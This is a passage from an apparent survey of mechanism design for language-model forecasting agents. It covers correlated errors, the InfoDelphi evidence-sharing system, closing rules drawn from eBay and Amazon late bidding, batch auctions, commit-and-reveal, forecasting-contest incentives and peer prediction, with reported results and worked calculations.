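Agents that answer separately can all be wrong in the same way. Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to make the same factual errors and to be misled by the same document. Hashemi and colleagues found signs of this similarity among agents that had no contact. They measured how unevenly popularity was spread across songs, on a scale where 0 means that all songs are equally popular and values near 1 mean that a few dominate. The agents' recommendations averaged 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people. The agents favoured the same few songs even though their personas had different tastes.

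Using models from several companies helps only partly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer (cited in Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*).

Correlated errors limit what a sponsor gains from more agents. If each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c, the average of J forecasts has an error variance of

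σ²(c + (1 − c)/J).

With c = 0.5, three agents reduce the variance to 67% of σ² and ten reduce it to 55%. No number of agents can bring it below 50%, the level that two agents with independent errors would reach.

Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. In the launch example, where each signal is right 70% of the time, suppose four agents say "on time" and a fifth has an unfavourable signal. If all five signals are independent, the four agents are right with probability 0.93. If the four are copies that read the same report, they have only one signal between them, and the probability is 0.5.

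A designer can measure how correlated agents' errors are by running the agents separately on resolved questions. If the correlation rises when the agents can see each other's answers, copying has added to it.

### Exchanging evidence and dividing it up

Li and colleagues built a forecasting system, InfoDelphi, that tries to reduce copying and shared errors by controlling what agents read. It is named after the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds of structured feedback. For each question, InfoDelphi ranks up to 20 documents by how well their words match the question. It gives the top half to all three agents and divides the rest among them, so each agent has some documents that the others don't.

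In InfoDelphi, each agent makes a forecast and explains it, citing documents. In the second round, the agents see one another's reasons and the full text of every cited document, but not one another's forecasts. They then forecast again. InfoDelphi averages the new forecasts. Because language models tend to overestimate the chance that an event will happen, it then moves the average towards 30%, by half the distance if the average is higher and by a fifth if it is lower.

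One question asked whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, 2025. Two agents began at 97% because they had read about the leaders' summit in August. The third began at 3% because its documents described that summit as a past event, with no further meeting planned. A majority vote on these initial forecasts would have predicted a meeting. After the agents exchanged answers, their forecasts were 7%, 4% and 8%, and no meeting took place.

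Li and colleagues tested the system on PolyGym, a set of 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and on 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. The table gives Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

| What agents read, and what they exchange | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| All documents; forecasts and reasons | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
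| All documents; reasons and citations only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Divided documents; reasons and citations only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Same, with the final adjustment | 0.1575 | 0.2006 |
| No agents: the base rate for every question | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

The first row is an ordinary debate, the best of the nine other methods that Li and colleagues tried. The full system improved on it by 13% on PolyGym and 18% on FutureX. Some of that improvement came from the final adjustment, which any method could use. With the same adjustment, the debate's scores improved to 0.1650 on PolyGym and 0.2064 on FutureX, and its remaining gaps with the full system were no longer statistically significant. The nine other methods were also weak, since none beat the base rate, although the base rate is known only in hindsight.

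Which part of the method mattered depended on the set of questions. On PolyGym, hiding the forecasts produced almost all the improvement before the adjustment, and dividing the documents added nothing. On FutureX, the reverse was true. A designer has reason to do both, especially as dividing the documents reduced the text the agents had to read by about 20% compared with the debate.

Li and colleagues also found that when every agent read all the documents, one round of debate removed about three-quarters of their disagreement and left their errors almost perfectly correlated. The agents kept more of their disagreement when the documents were divided among them. Most of the initial disagreement came from the documents rather than chance, since 72% of it remained when the researchers removed the randomness from the model's output. Running the same model many times on the same documents is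 therefore a poor substitute for giving it different ones.

Agents need to see the documents behind an argument, because an argument can persuade them even when it is wrong. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment on MMLU, wrong peers who added a one-line reason persuaded slightly more models (25%) than those who gave only an answer (23%). Wrong peers who claimed to be certain persuaded fewer (19%).

InfoDelphi cannot supply evidence that none of its agents has. For example, it gave a 17% chance that an American football player would change teams before a deadline because no document mentioned a possible trade, but the trade happened. InfoDelphi also relies on agents to cite the documents that matter. These agents had no reason to withhold anything, but an agent that benefited from withholding could leave its best document uncited.

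### Telling agents to resist the group

A designer might instead tell agents to stand firm. Hussain and Nielbo tested this by measuring resistance, which is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it gives up a wrong answer when its peers are right. On MMLU, without any special prompt, resistance averaged 75% and receptivity averaged 60%.

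Of the methods Hussain and Nielbo took from earlier research, Reflection increased resistance on MMLU the most, by 7.9 percentage points, but it reduced receptivity by 15.3 points. To avoid this trade-off, they wrote their own prompt, which told the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. This prompt raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7. Nothing in the model's input distinguishes a right group from a wrong one, so a prompt that makes the model less likely to adopt a wrong group's answer also makes it less likely to adopt a right group's answer.

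Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on who is usually right. Take the cases where an agent and a unanimous group disagree and one of them is correct, and let r be the share in which it is the agent. If the measured rates carry over, Reflection changes the agent's accuracy in those cases by

7.9r − 15.3(1 − r)

percentage points. This is positive only if r is above 0.66. Against four peers with independent evidence of the same quality, an agent will rarely be right that often. Resistance makes more sense when the peers are copies that share a source, or when the question tests recall. On SimpleQA, Reflection gained 10.0 points of resistance for 8.0 of receptivity, so r need only exceed 0.44.

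Adding a dissenting peer reduces copying only if that peer is right. One correct peer among the wrong ones reduced copying on MMLU from 23% to 15%. A devil's advocate who gave a second wrong answer made no reliable difference.

Working through a problem step by step before answering was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity, and it did so only on some questions. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the models could derive the answer, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, neither changed much. On GPQA, where the models' derivations often failed, resistance rose but receptivity fell by 10 points. These models were fairly small, from 14 to 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones can derive more. For questions whose answers no model can derive, Hussain and Nielbo expect that letting the agent look something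 up or run a calculation would have the same effect, but they have not tested this.

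## Choosing deadlines and the order of reporting

After deciding what agents see of each other, a designer chooses when they may report. The table compares six timing rules. A hard close is a fixed deadline, and a soft close is a deadline that the sponsor extends whenever someone acts near the end. With a random close, nobody knows in advance when reporting will stop. In a batch, the sponsor collects everything that arrives during an interval and processes it together.

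| Rule | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed turns | Races to report first | Evidence that arrives after an agent's last turn is lost | Agents with several turns save their evidence for the last one |
| Free timing, hard close | Reporting that never ends | Interim forecasts lack evidence | Agents report in the last seconds, and some reports arrive too late |
| Soft close | Last-second reports that nobody can answer | The closing time is uncertain | Agents still wait if they profit from hearing others first |
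| Random close | Waiting safely for a known last moment | An early close cuts off evidence | A small risk of closure does not deter waiting |
| Simultaneous sealed reports | Copying, and waiting to see what others say | Agents cannot build on each other's evidence | Agents share their reports privately beforehand |
| Batches | Races won by tiny differences in speed | Every report waits for the end of its interval | Agents let a batch pass to see what others report |

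Fixed turns are the easiest rule to analyse. Under a market scoring rule, an agent with exactly one turn gains nothing by delaying or misreporting. Its place in the order still affects its pay, as in the two-coin market, so a fair sponsor would draw the order at random. However, an agent cannot report news that arrives after its turn. Extra turns solve this but give agents a reason to wait when their pieces of evidence are complements. A sponsor that wants a running forecast may therefore let agents report whenever they like, which makes the closing rule important.

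### Late bidding on eBay and Amazon

Online auctions provide some of the best evidence on closing rules. Around 2000, eBay and Amazon ran auctions in which bidders told the site the most they would pay. The site then bid for them, going only as high as needed to keep them ahead, so the winner paid slightly more than the second-highest bid. eBay's auctions had a hard close, ending at a fixed time, while Amazon's had a soft close, ending only when ten minutes had passed without a bid.

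Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 480 auctions on eBay and Amazon. On eBay, the last bid came in the final five minutes in 40% of computer auctions and 59% of antiques auctions. On Amazon, it did so in about 3% of auctions in both categories. Of the 240 eBay auctions, 89 had a bid in the last minute and 29 had one in the last ten seconds. Only one Amazon bid came in the last minute.

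The winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, but entering a true maximum on the first day can still leave a bidder worse off than waiting, because some rivals start low and raise their bids only when someone overtakes them. Suppose Bob would pay up to $100 for a camera but has entered $40, and Alice would pay $80. If she enters $80 early, Bob raises his bid until he passes her. If she enters it seconds before a hard close, he has no time to respond and she wins for just over $40.

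Roth and Ockenfels give two further reasons to wait. Late bids sometimes fail to arrive, so if everyone waits, each bidder has some chance of winning at a low price. Experts may also wait to hide what they know, because other bidders can infer from a known antiques dealer's bid that the piece is probably genuine. One dealer said in the survey that an expert who bids early has "authenticated the item for free". Hiding expertise is the reason that applies most directly to forecasting, and it fits the finding that late bids make up a larger share for antiques than for computers, which are easier to value.

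A soft close removes most of the benefit of waiting, because other bidders always have time to respond. Experienced bidders seem to have learned this, since they bid later than novices on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon. Procrastination would not produce opposite trends on the two sites. Roth and Ockenfels's survey of late bidders also supports a strategic explanation, although only 20% of the 368 people contacted replied. Of those who did, 91% said they usually planned to bid late.

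Late bidders risked missing the close. In the survey, 86% said this had happened to at least one of their bids. A hard close therefore loses some bids, which lowers the seller's revenue when bidders already know what the item is worth to them. When expertise matters, the effect on revenue is less clear, because experts may prefer auctions in which they can protect their information. A sponsor that wants expert forecasters faces the same trade-off if it can't pay them enough to report early.

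### The same rules in the laboratory and with language models

People chose which site to use, so differences between eBay's and Amazon's customers might explain part of the gap. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, ruled this out by assigning people to the rules at random. Pairs of bidders competed for an artificial item worth between $6 and $10 to each of them. Under every rule, about 40% of bidders bid late in the first auction. By the eighteenth, the share had fallen to about 10% with a soft close, but had risen to 50% with a hard close when a fifth of late bids failed to arrive, and to 80% with a hard close when every late bid arrived.

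A reliable connection increased late bidding. This suggests that people were mainly trying to avoid bidding wars, because late bidding should have fallen if they had been waiting in the hope that rivals' bids would fail. Software agents' messages rarely go missing, so a hard close may encourage more waiting among them than it did on eBay.

The experiment also shows how much late bidding harms anyone who relies on the price before the close. With experienced bidders, the price at the end of the early stage was more than 90% of the final price under the soft close. Under the hard close, it was about 70% when a fifth of late bids went missing and less than 50% when all of them arrived. Late bidding had less effect on who won. In the later auctions under the hard close, the bidder who valued the item more won 98% of the time when all late bids arrived and 88% when a fifth went missing.

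Language-model bidders respond to the closing rule in the same direction as human bidders. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) simulated ten-period eBay auctions with three bidders, all OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under a hard close, the winning bid came in the last period in 63% of auctions (19 of 30). Under a soft close, it came in the last scheduled period in 7% (2 of 30) and during an extension in one other auction. The median winning bid came in the last period under the hard close and between the fifth and sixth periods under the soft close.

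These bidders knew exactly what the item was worth to them, so they had no expert knowledge to hide. Shah and colleagues also timed the winning bid by the last time the eventual winner raised its maximum, so a bidder that raised its bid a little in every period would count as late even though it had not held back. GPT-4o may also have learned from the advice about last-minute bidding common online. The result is good evidence that a closing rule changes when language models act, but weaker evidence that they wait to conceal information.

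### Why a soft close does less for forecasts

A late bidder in an auction gains because nobody can respond, whereas a forecaster with complementary evidence gains by hearing from others first. The forecaster has no reason to fear a response, because under a market scoring rule later reports do not change what the sponsor owes for an earlier one. A soft close, which extends the deadline after a late submission, therefore does not remove the forecaster's motive for waiting.

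A soft close can still improve the closing forecast, even if agents report no earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob both have heads in the two-coin market, and both wait until the last second of a hard close. Each replaces the opening forecast of 0.25 with 0.5 without seeing the other's report. The market closes at 0.5, although together they know that both coins landed heads. With a soft close, the second agent would have time to see the first report and move the forecast to 1.

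Closing the market at a random time discourages waiting by making it risky. If the market might close before Alice's second turn, waiting for Bob earns her 0.347 nats only if it stays open. Reporting first earns her 0.216 nats for certain, so she reports first only if the chance of closure is above 38%. A market with that chance of closing after every round would last fewer than three rounds on average. If the chance is smaller, she still waits, and the sponsor loses her evidence whenever the market closes before her second turn.

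The sponsor could create the same incentive without closing the market to anyone by cutting the stakes by more than 38% before her second turn. Reducing the stakes over time also makes sense when early forecasts are more useful. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) points out that information often becomes less valuable as the outcome approaches, but that existing market makers kept their incentives constant.

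### When being first is worth too much

Paying agents to hurry can also lead them to spend money on getting information only moments sooner. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) describes "courtsiders", people whom bettors pay to attend tennis matches and send back the score a few seconds before the broadcast. The bettors profit by trading first on information that everyone else would have had moments later. In financial markets, a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago cut the round-trip message time from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds.

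Language-model agents can give faster sellers an advantage by accepting the first offer they receive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for one of the offers. The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, along with the smaller open models GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B.

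Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. The advantage was smallest, and below that range, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

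Accepting the first offer is a mistake only if a better one would have followed. In a companion test of search results, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, customers lost nothing by accepting quickly. A further experiment suggests that quick acceptance can hurt customers in more varied markets. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

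The companion test also suggests that a marketplace could remedy this by holding proposals until a set time and showing them together. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for any position when they saw the three businesses in a single list. Qwen3-4B did have a preference, choosing the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors, so the marketplace should also shuffle the order. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so a designer using newer ones should repeat both tests.

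### Batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed this kind of remedy for financial markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. According to Schoenebeck and colleagues, the paper showed that the race to be first generates profits that harm liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price.

When news makes a market maker's quoted price out of date in a continuous market, the market maker races to withdraw the quote before others trade on it. Against nine equally fast traders, it loses nine times in ten and has to charge all its customers more to cover the losses. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and executes them together at one price. The market maker has until the end of the interval to withdraw its quote, and traders who want the old price must outbid each other, which moves the price to its new level.

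Small advantages in speed matter much less when an exchange runs auctions at fixed intervals. If it ran one every 100 milliseconds, a trader with a lead of 1.4 milliseconds would benefit only from news that arrived in the last 1.4 milliseconds of an interval, which would be 1.4% of news if it arrived at random moments.

The main objection to batch markets is that everyone has to wait, including people who would rather trade immediately. Those people can take their orders to a market that trades continuously, which may leave the batch market with too few orders to set a good price. A sponsor that runs the only market on a question doesn't need to worry about losing traders, but it must choose an interval between batches that suits its agents. Agents that take minutes to read a document need longer intervals than trading programs do.

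Collecting reports in batches does not stop agents from waiting when they profit from it. Each interval ends in its own hard close, and an agent with complementary evidence can skip one batch, read the results and report in the next.

### Sealed reports and commit-and-reveal

If a sponsor accepts only one batch of simultaneous sealed reports, agents can neither copy each other nor wait. Averaging the reports can lose evidence, as when two agents who each see heads in the two-coin market both report 0.5, so the sponsor should also collect the evidence behind each forecast.

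Sealed reports also prevent agents from learning during the process. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, sealed bids produced the lowest revenue and most often gave the item to the wrong bidder. Inexperienced bidders bid too low and had no chance to correct themselves.

Agents may not trust the sponsor to keep their reports secret, especially if the sponsor also trades or bargains. Commit-and-reveal lets them prove what they decided without showing it to anyone until later:

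1. The sponsor announces the question, the form of the reports, a deadline for committing and a later deadline for opening.
2. Each agent writes its report, adds its name and a long random number, and runs the text through a cryptographic hash function. This produces a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from it or find a different text that matches.
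3. Each agent publishes its fingerprint before the first deadline.
4. After that deadline, each agent publishes the original text.
5. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints and reject a text that does not match.

Without the random number, a rival could work out the forecast by computing the fingerprint of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched. The name prevents a rival from publishing a copy of someone else's fingerprint and then copying the text when the owner reveals it.

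The procedure cannot force an agent to open its report. Suppose the sponsor pays for improvements on a forecast of 0.5 under the logarithmic rule, and an agent has committed to 0.9. The others open their reports first, and their evidence lowers the agent's belief to 0.2. If it opens its own report, its expected payment is now

0.2 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.17,

so it would rather say nothing. The sponsor can demand a deposit in advance and keep it if the agent refuses to open. A deposit of 1.61, the most the agent could lose on that report, is always enough. A sponsor that does not know the report must set the deposit by the most extreme forecast it allows. If reports must lie between 1% and 99%, the largest possible loss is 3.91.

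Even a large deposit may not recover the evidence if the agent has an outside reason to hide it or has crashed. Commit-and-reveal also cannot stop agents from abstaining, committing to a vague forecast, or exchanging reports before they commit. An agent with several identities can commit to a different forecast under each and open only the one that looks best, unless the deposits make this too expensive. If the agents trust the sponsor, it is simpler for the sponsor to hold the reports itself, because then no agent can refuse to open one.

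### Paying for timely reports without a race

Schoenebeck and colleagues designed two markets that change the payment so that agents have less reason to race. One of their examples shows the waste they want to avoid. Each agent decides how much to spend on finding the answer to a question, and its chance of success is three times the amount it spends. The answer is worth 1 to the sponsor, and the first agent to report it earns 1. If several agents find it, each is equally likely to be first.

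With ten agents, their formulas imply that the best total to spend is 0.38, which gives a 70% chance that somebody finds the answer and a net gain of 0.32. Agents that compete to be first spend 0.97 in total and find the answer 97% of the time, which leaves no net gain.

Their Fair Prediction Market is for a sponsor that needs a forecast by one deadline. It pays each agent as if it had reported last: the score of the forecast based on everyone's evidence minus the score of the forecast without that agent's evidence. In the example, an agent now earns 1 only if nobody else finds the answer. It therefore gains less from spending heavily on evidence that others will probably find too, and in equilibrium the ten agents spend 0.38.

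Each agent reports the strength of its evidence instead of a final probability, so that the market can calculate a forecast with any one agent left out. A report of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the event by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a report of 0.5 leaves them unchanged.

The second design, the Marginal Value Prediction Market, is for information that loses value over time. At each moment, it compares the current forecast with what the forecast would have been without the agent's report. It weights the difference by how useful a forecast is at that moment and adds up the results.

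Suppose the sponsor is equally likely to need the forecast at any time in the next ten days, and Alice and Bob have the two 80% signals from the earlier example. Alice's report is worth 0.193 nats while hers is the only one and 0.126 once Bob has reported too. If Bob reports at the start, Alice earns 0.126 by reporting immediately but only 0.063 by waiting five days. If she reports one second before Bob, she earns the higher rate for only that second. In an ordinary market, the same one-second lead would be worth 0.066 nats.

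Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that both markets have an equilibrium in which agents report honestly and spend the amount that is best overall among outcomes where all agents behave alike. In the second market, they also report as soon as they have a signal. The proofs require each agent to report only once, which fits poorly with a long-running question such as the product launch, where an agent may receive several pieces of news.

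The guarantees also require signals that are equal in quality and independent given the outcome, so they do not cover complements like the two coins. Paying each agent in the two-coin market as if it had reported last would take an average of 0.693 nats in total, but the agents' combined evidence removes only 0.562 nats of uncertainty.

### When to show agents what others have done

A sponsor can also choose when agents observe each other. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this by having ten copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six group games for 20 rounds. They let some agents see what certain others had done in earlier rounds, and spread these observations evenly over the game, concentrated them early or concentrated them late. They compared the three schedules at the same total amount of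 observation, once with a small total and once with a large one, and ran every combination 12 times.

None of the 12 comparisons between early and late disclosure was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A separate test found the three schedules equivalent to within a set margin in only four of the 12 cases, so whether timing matters in the other eight is unresolved.

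The clearest pattern came from a congestion game, in which agents choose whether to visit a venue that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Late disclosure reduced the group's payoff by 21% with the small total and 33% with the large one, compared with steady disclosure. In another game, the group earned nothing unless its contributions reached a threshold. With the large total, early disclosure reduced the payoff by 24% and late disclosure by 18%, relative to steady disclosure. Ilami and Heydari treat these results as exploratory.

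The agents saw one another's actions but not one another's forecasts or private evidence, so the experiment tested coordination more than withholding. The results give a sponsor no general reason to prefer early or late disclosure. But if agents need to avoid all making the same choice, the congestion results are a reason to test a late schedule before adopting it.

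## Choosing what agents are paid or rewarded for

After setting the deadlines, a sponsor has to decide how to reward reports. For a software agent, a reward can mean different things. During training, it is a number that the training program uses to make some behaviour more likely. After training, it may only be an instruction in the prompt to maximise winnings. It can also be money for the agent's owner, who may keep, retrain or replace the agent depending on the results.

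A theorem about payoff maximisers predicts an agent's behaviour only if something has pushed the agent towards its best strategy. Training on the actual payment rule can do this, although the trading programs in Dou and colleagues' study also learned some costly mistakes. A prompt only describes the payment. Galanis told some language-model traders to maximise their payoff over all their remaining turns and others to consider only the current turn. Across 1,772 markets, the choice of instruction made no significant difference to accuracy.

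The traders' public comments suggest why. The traders revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to end, even when it had several rounds left. At their own last turn, when they had nothing to lose by being honest, they revealed no more than usual. Such agents may keep withholding information after a designer has removed the gain from doing so, and may overlook a gain the designer has left.

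A prompt can also unintentionally discourage an agent from trading. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), agents told to avoid risk rarely traded, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment.

Owners will often judge an agent by its trading profit. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, object that profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. They cite a trial in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. The models lost between 16% and 31% on the Kalshi exchange, but only 1.1% on average on the Polymarket exchange.

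One benchmark scores an agent by subtracting the squared error of its forecast from the squared error of the market price, so an agent that copies the price scores zero. A sponsor needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02, and about four times as many for an advantage of 0.01. Rewards based on a few dozen questions will therefore mostly reflect luck.

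### Contests reward exaggeration

Many sponsors reward only the best forecaster. Suppose ten agents forecast an event whose true probability is 60%, and the one with the smallest squared error wins a single prize. If all ten report 60%, they tie and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 100% while the others report 60%, it wins whenever the event happens, so its chance of the prize is 60%.

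*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. Andrew Landgraf, who built the winning model in its 2017 college basketball contest, modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

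Adding more questions to a forecasting contest does not reliably make forecasters report honestly. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show that the best forecaster may gain by reporting more moderate beliefs than it holds, however many events there are. The likely winner has the most to lose from bad luck, and moderate forecasts reduce that risk. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's ability and about the events.

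Witkowski and colleagues' repair is to choose the winner by a weighted lottery. Each of n forecasters gets a score R between 0 and 1, such as one minus the squared error, and wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own R − average R of the others).

These probabilities always add up to one. An agent's report affects only its own score, so the agent maximises its chance of winning by maximising its expected score, which it does by reporting honestly. In the example, an agent that reports 60% along with everyone else still wins 10% of the time. If it reports 100%, its chance of winning is 11.6% when the event happens and 3.6% when it does not, or 8.4% on average.

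The lottery that keeps forecasters honest often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. Even a perfect forecaster among n forecasters wins with probability at most 2/n. For a series of independent events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but slowly. If two forecasters' scores differ by 0.02 on average, the better one wins each lottery 51% of the time and needs about 6,800 events for a 95% chance of the prize.

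A sponsor needs fewer events if it can accept approximately honest forecasts. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) analyses a contest in which each forecaster's weight grows exponentially with its score, and the winner is drawn at random with probability proportional to weight. The number of events this contest needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it would if every forecaster were honest.

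People run contests partly because a big prize attracts attention and a single payment is cheap to make. Neither reason matters much for software agents, so a sponsor can usually pay each agent based on its own score. The sponsor should still watch for hidden contests. A company that keeps only the agent at the top of a leaderboard is running a winner-takes-all contest, however it describes payment in the agents' prompts.

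### Paying everyone for the joint forecast

When agents' pieces of evidence are complements, paying each agent for its own improvement to the forecast still leaves them a reason to wait. A sponsor can remove that reason by paying all of them for the same forecast. Suppose Alice and Bob are each paid half of the total improvement between the opening forecast and the last one. If Alice is going to reveal her evidence anyway, the last forecast and her payment will be the same whether she reveals it before or after Bob.

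The table applies this to the "both heads" case, where Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. In the last row, the sponsor measures how much each of the three reports improves on the opening forecast, averages the results and splits the average equally.

| Expected payment to Alice, in nats | Reveals first | Waits for Bob | Never reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market scoring rule | 0.216 | 0.347 | 0 |
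| Half the final improvement | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.108 |
| Half the average improvement over three reports | 0.223 | 0.130 | 0.072 |

Alice is indifferent about when she discloses if the final improvement is split, and she strictly prefers to disclose early if every stage is scored. The same is true for substitutes, because more evidence never lowers the expected score of a forecast that uses it properly.

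*Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes a version in which agents describe their evidence in ordinary language. A language model combines the descriptions into one forecast, and the sponsor pays every agent more when that forecast has a smaller error. Honesty is then an equilibrium if any false report would raise the expected error.

Della Penna's example has six agents and a question about whether two hidden yes-or-no facts differ. Three agents have clues about the first fact and three about the second, and each clue is right two-thirds of the time. As in the earlier market on whether two coins landed differently, no agent can profit from its own clue alone. The shared payment gives each agent a reason to report if the others do, but silence is also an equilibrium, because no agent can improve the forecast if all the others stay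 quiet. The example also overstates how accurate the forecast can be, since even perfect pooling would find the right answer only 62% of the time.

*Evidence Markets*, a related 2026 proposal, would let traders submit evidence as well as beliefs. People betting on which of two language models is better could also contribute test questions that help settle the bet.

A shared payment weakens the incentive to gather evidence. Suppose Alice has to spend 0.2 to look at her coin. Once Bob has reported, her coin adds 0.347 to the joint improvement, but she receives only half of that, or 0.173, so she does not look. With more agents, each one's share is smaller. The sponsor could pay every agent the whole improvement, but its bill would grow with the number of agents.

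The sponsor also cannot tell from the payments who contributed what, because a useless agent earns as much as a good one. A training program that uses the shared score will reinforce the useless agent's behaviour too. The sponsor can find out what each agent added by recomputing the forecast without that agent's report, as in Schoenebeck and colleagues' markets.

In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) keep individual payments but try to remove the gain from delay. Their market pays each agent as if it had reported immediately after the forecast in the market's history that gives it the highest expected payment, so an agent has no reason to wait for a forecast it disagrees with. The sponsor's maximum loss grows in proportion to the number of agents.

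The proof assumes that waiting does not change what an agent believes, which is a serious gap. In the earlier example with two signals that are each right 80% of the time, Alice would earn 0.193 nats under this rule by reporting first and 0.391 by reporting after Bob, because she could combine his evidence with her own and be paid for both. An ordinary market gives her a reason to report early in this case, so the rule creates the delay it was meant to prevent.

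### Questions that nobody will resolve

All these rules need an outcome to score against, but a sponsor may want forecasts of things that nobody will observe, such as whether a cancelled product would have sold well. Peer prediction replaces the outcome with another agent's report. The sponsor uses Alice's report to calculate a forecast of what Bob will report, and pays Alice according to how accurate that forecast is. Miller and colleagues showed in 2005 that honest reporting is an equilibrium of this scheme if the agents share a prior and their signals are related (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026).

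Simply paying Alice to agree with Bob would not work. Suppose 80% of products launch on time, and Alice and Bob each have a signal that is right 70% of the time. If Alice's signal is unfavourable, Bob's still has a 55% chance of being favourable, so she is more likely to match him by saying "on time" and hiding her evidence.

Peer prediction corrects for this, but it has equilibria other than honesty. If every agent always says "on time", their reports are predictable, and they may earn at least as much as they would by being honest, without looking at any evidence. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes correlated agreement, a remedy for agents that answer many similar questions. In the simplest case, Alice gains a point if her answer matches Bob's on the same question and loses one if it matches his answer to a different question. An agent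 that always gives the same answer gains and loses points equally often, so its average score is zero.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, need only one question. Their market works as follows:

1. The sponsor publishes an opening forecast. Agents arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report once each.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. A sponsor that wants about 25 reports sets it to 4%.
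3. The sponsor uses the last forecast, r, in place of the outcome. An agent that moved the forecast from p to q earns r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
4. The last k agents, including the one that made the final forecast, receive a flat fee instead.

For example, an agent that moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.331 if the market closes at 0.9. If later agents believe an honest report, the final forecast will on average equal the reporter's own belief, so the reporter predicts it best by reporting honestly. The danger is that a false report may also shift the final forecast.

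The earlier manufacturer example, in which a broken product suggests poor materials, shows how serious this can be. Alice's product is fine, so an honest report would move the forecast only from 0.50 to 0.48 and earn her 0.001. She could instead pretend it broke and report 0.91. If the next customer believes her and makes the final forecast, that forecast will also average about 0.91, and Alice will earn 0.38.

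Later customers' evidence gradually corrects the lie, but honesty pays better only after about 27 more reports. The flat fee ensures that at least k agents add evidence between each scored report and the point at which its reward is set. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best when k is large enough, and find that the required k depends mostly on how informative the signals are. The required k is high here because most customers' products survive, and survival is weak evidence about the materials.

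The equilibrium in which everyone repeats the opening forecast is unattractive because nobody improves the forecast, so nobody earns anything. The proof assumes that agents share a prior and that their signals are independent given the answer, so it does not cover complementary signals such as the two coins. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) adds that the last trader has great power over everyone's pay, and that agents who disagree about fundamentals may not share a prior. Srinivasan and colleagues say experiments are the most important next step.

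### Training language models by peer prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several "participant" models answer the same question. An "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read is scored by the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The idea is that a good answer helps the expert predict other answers, including other participants' mistakes.

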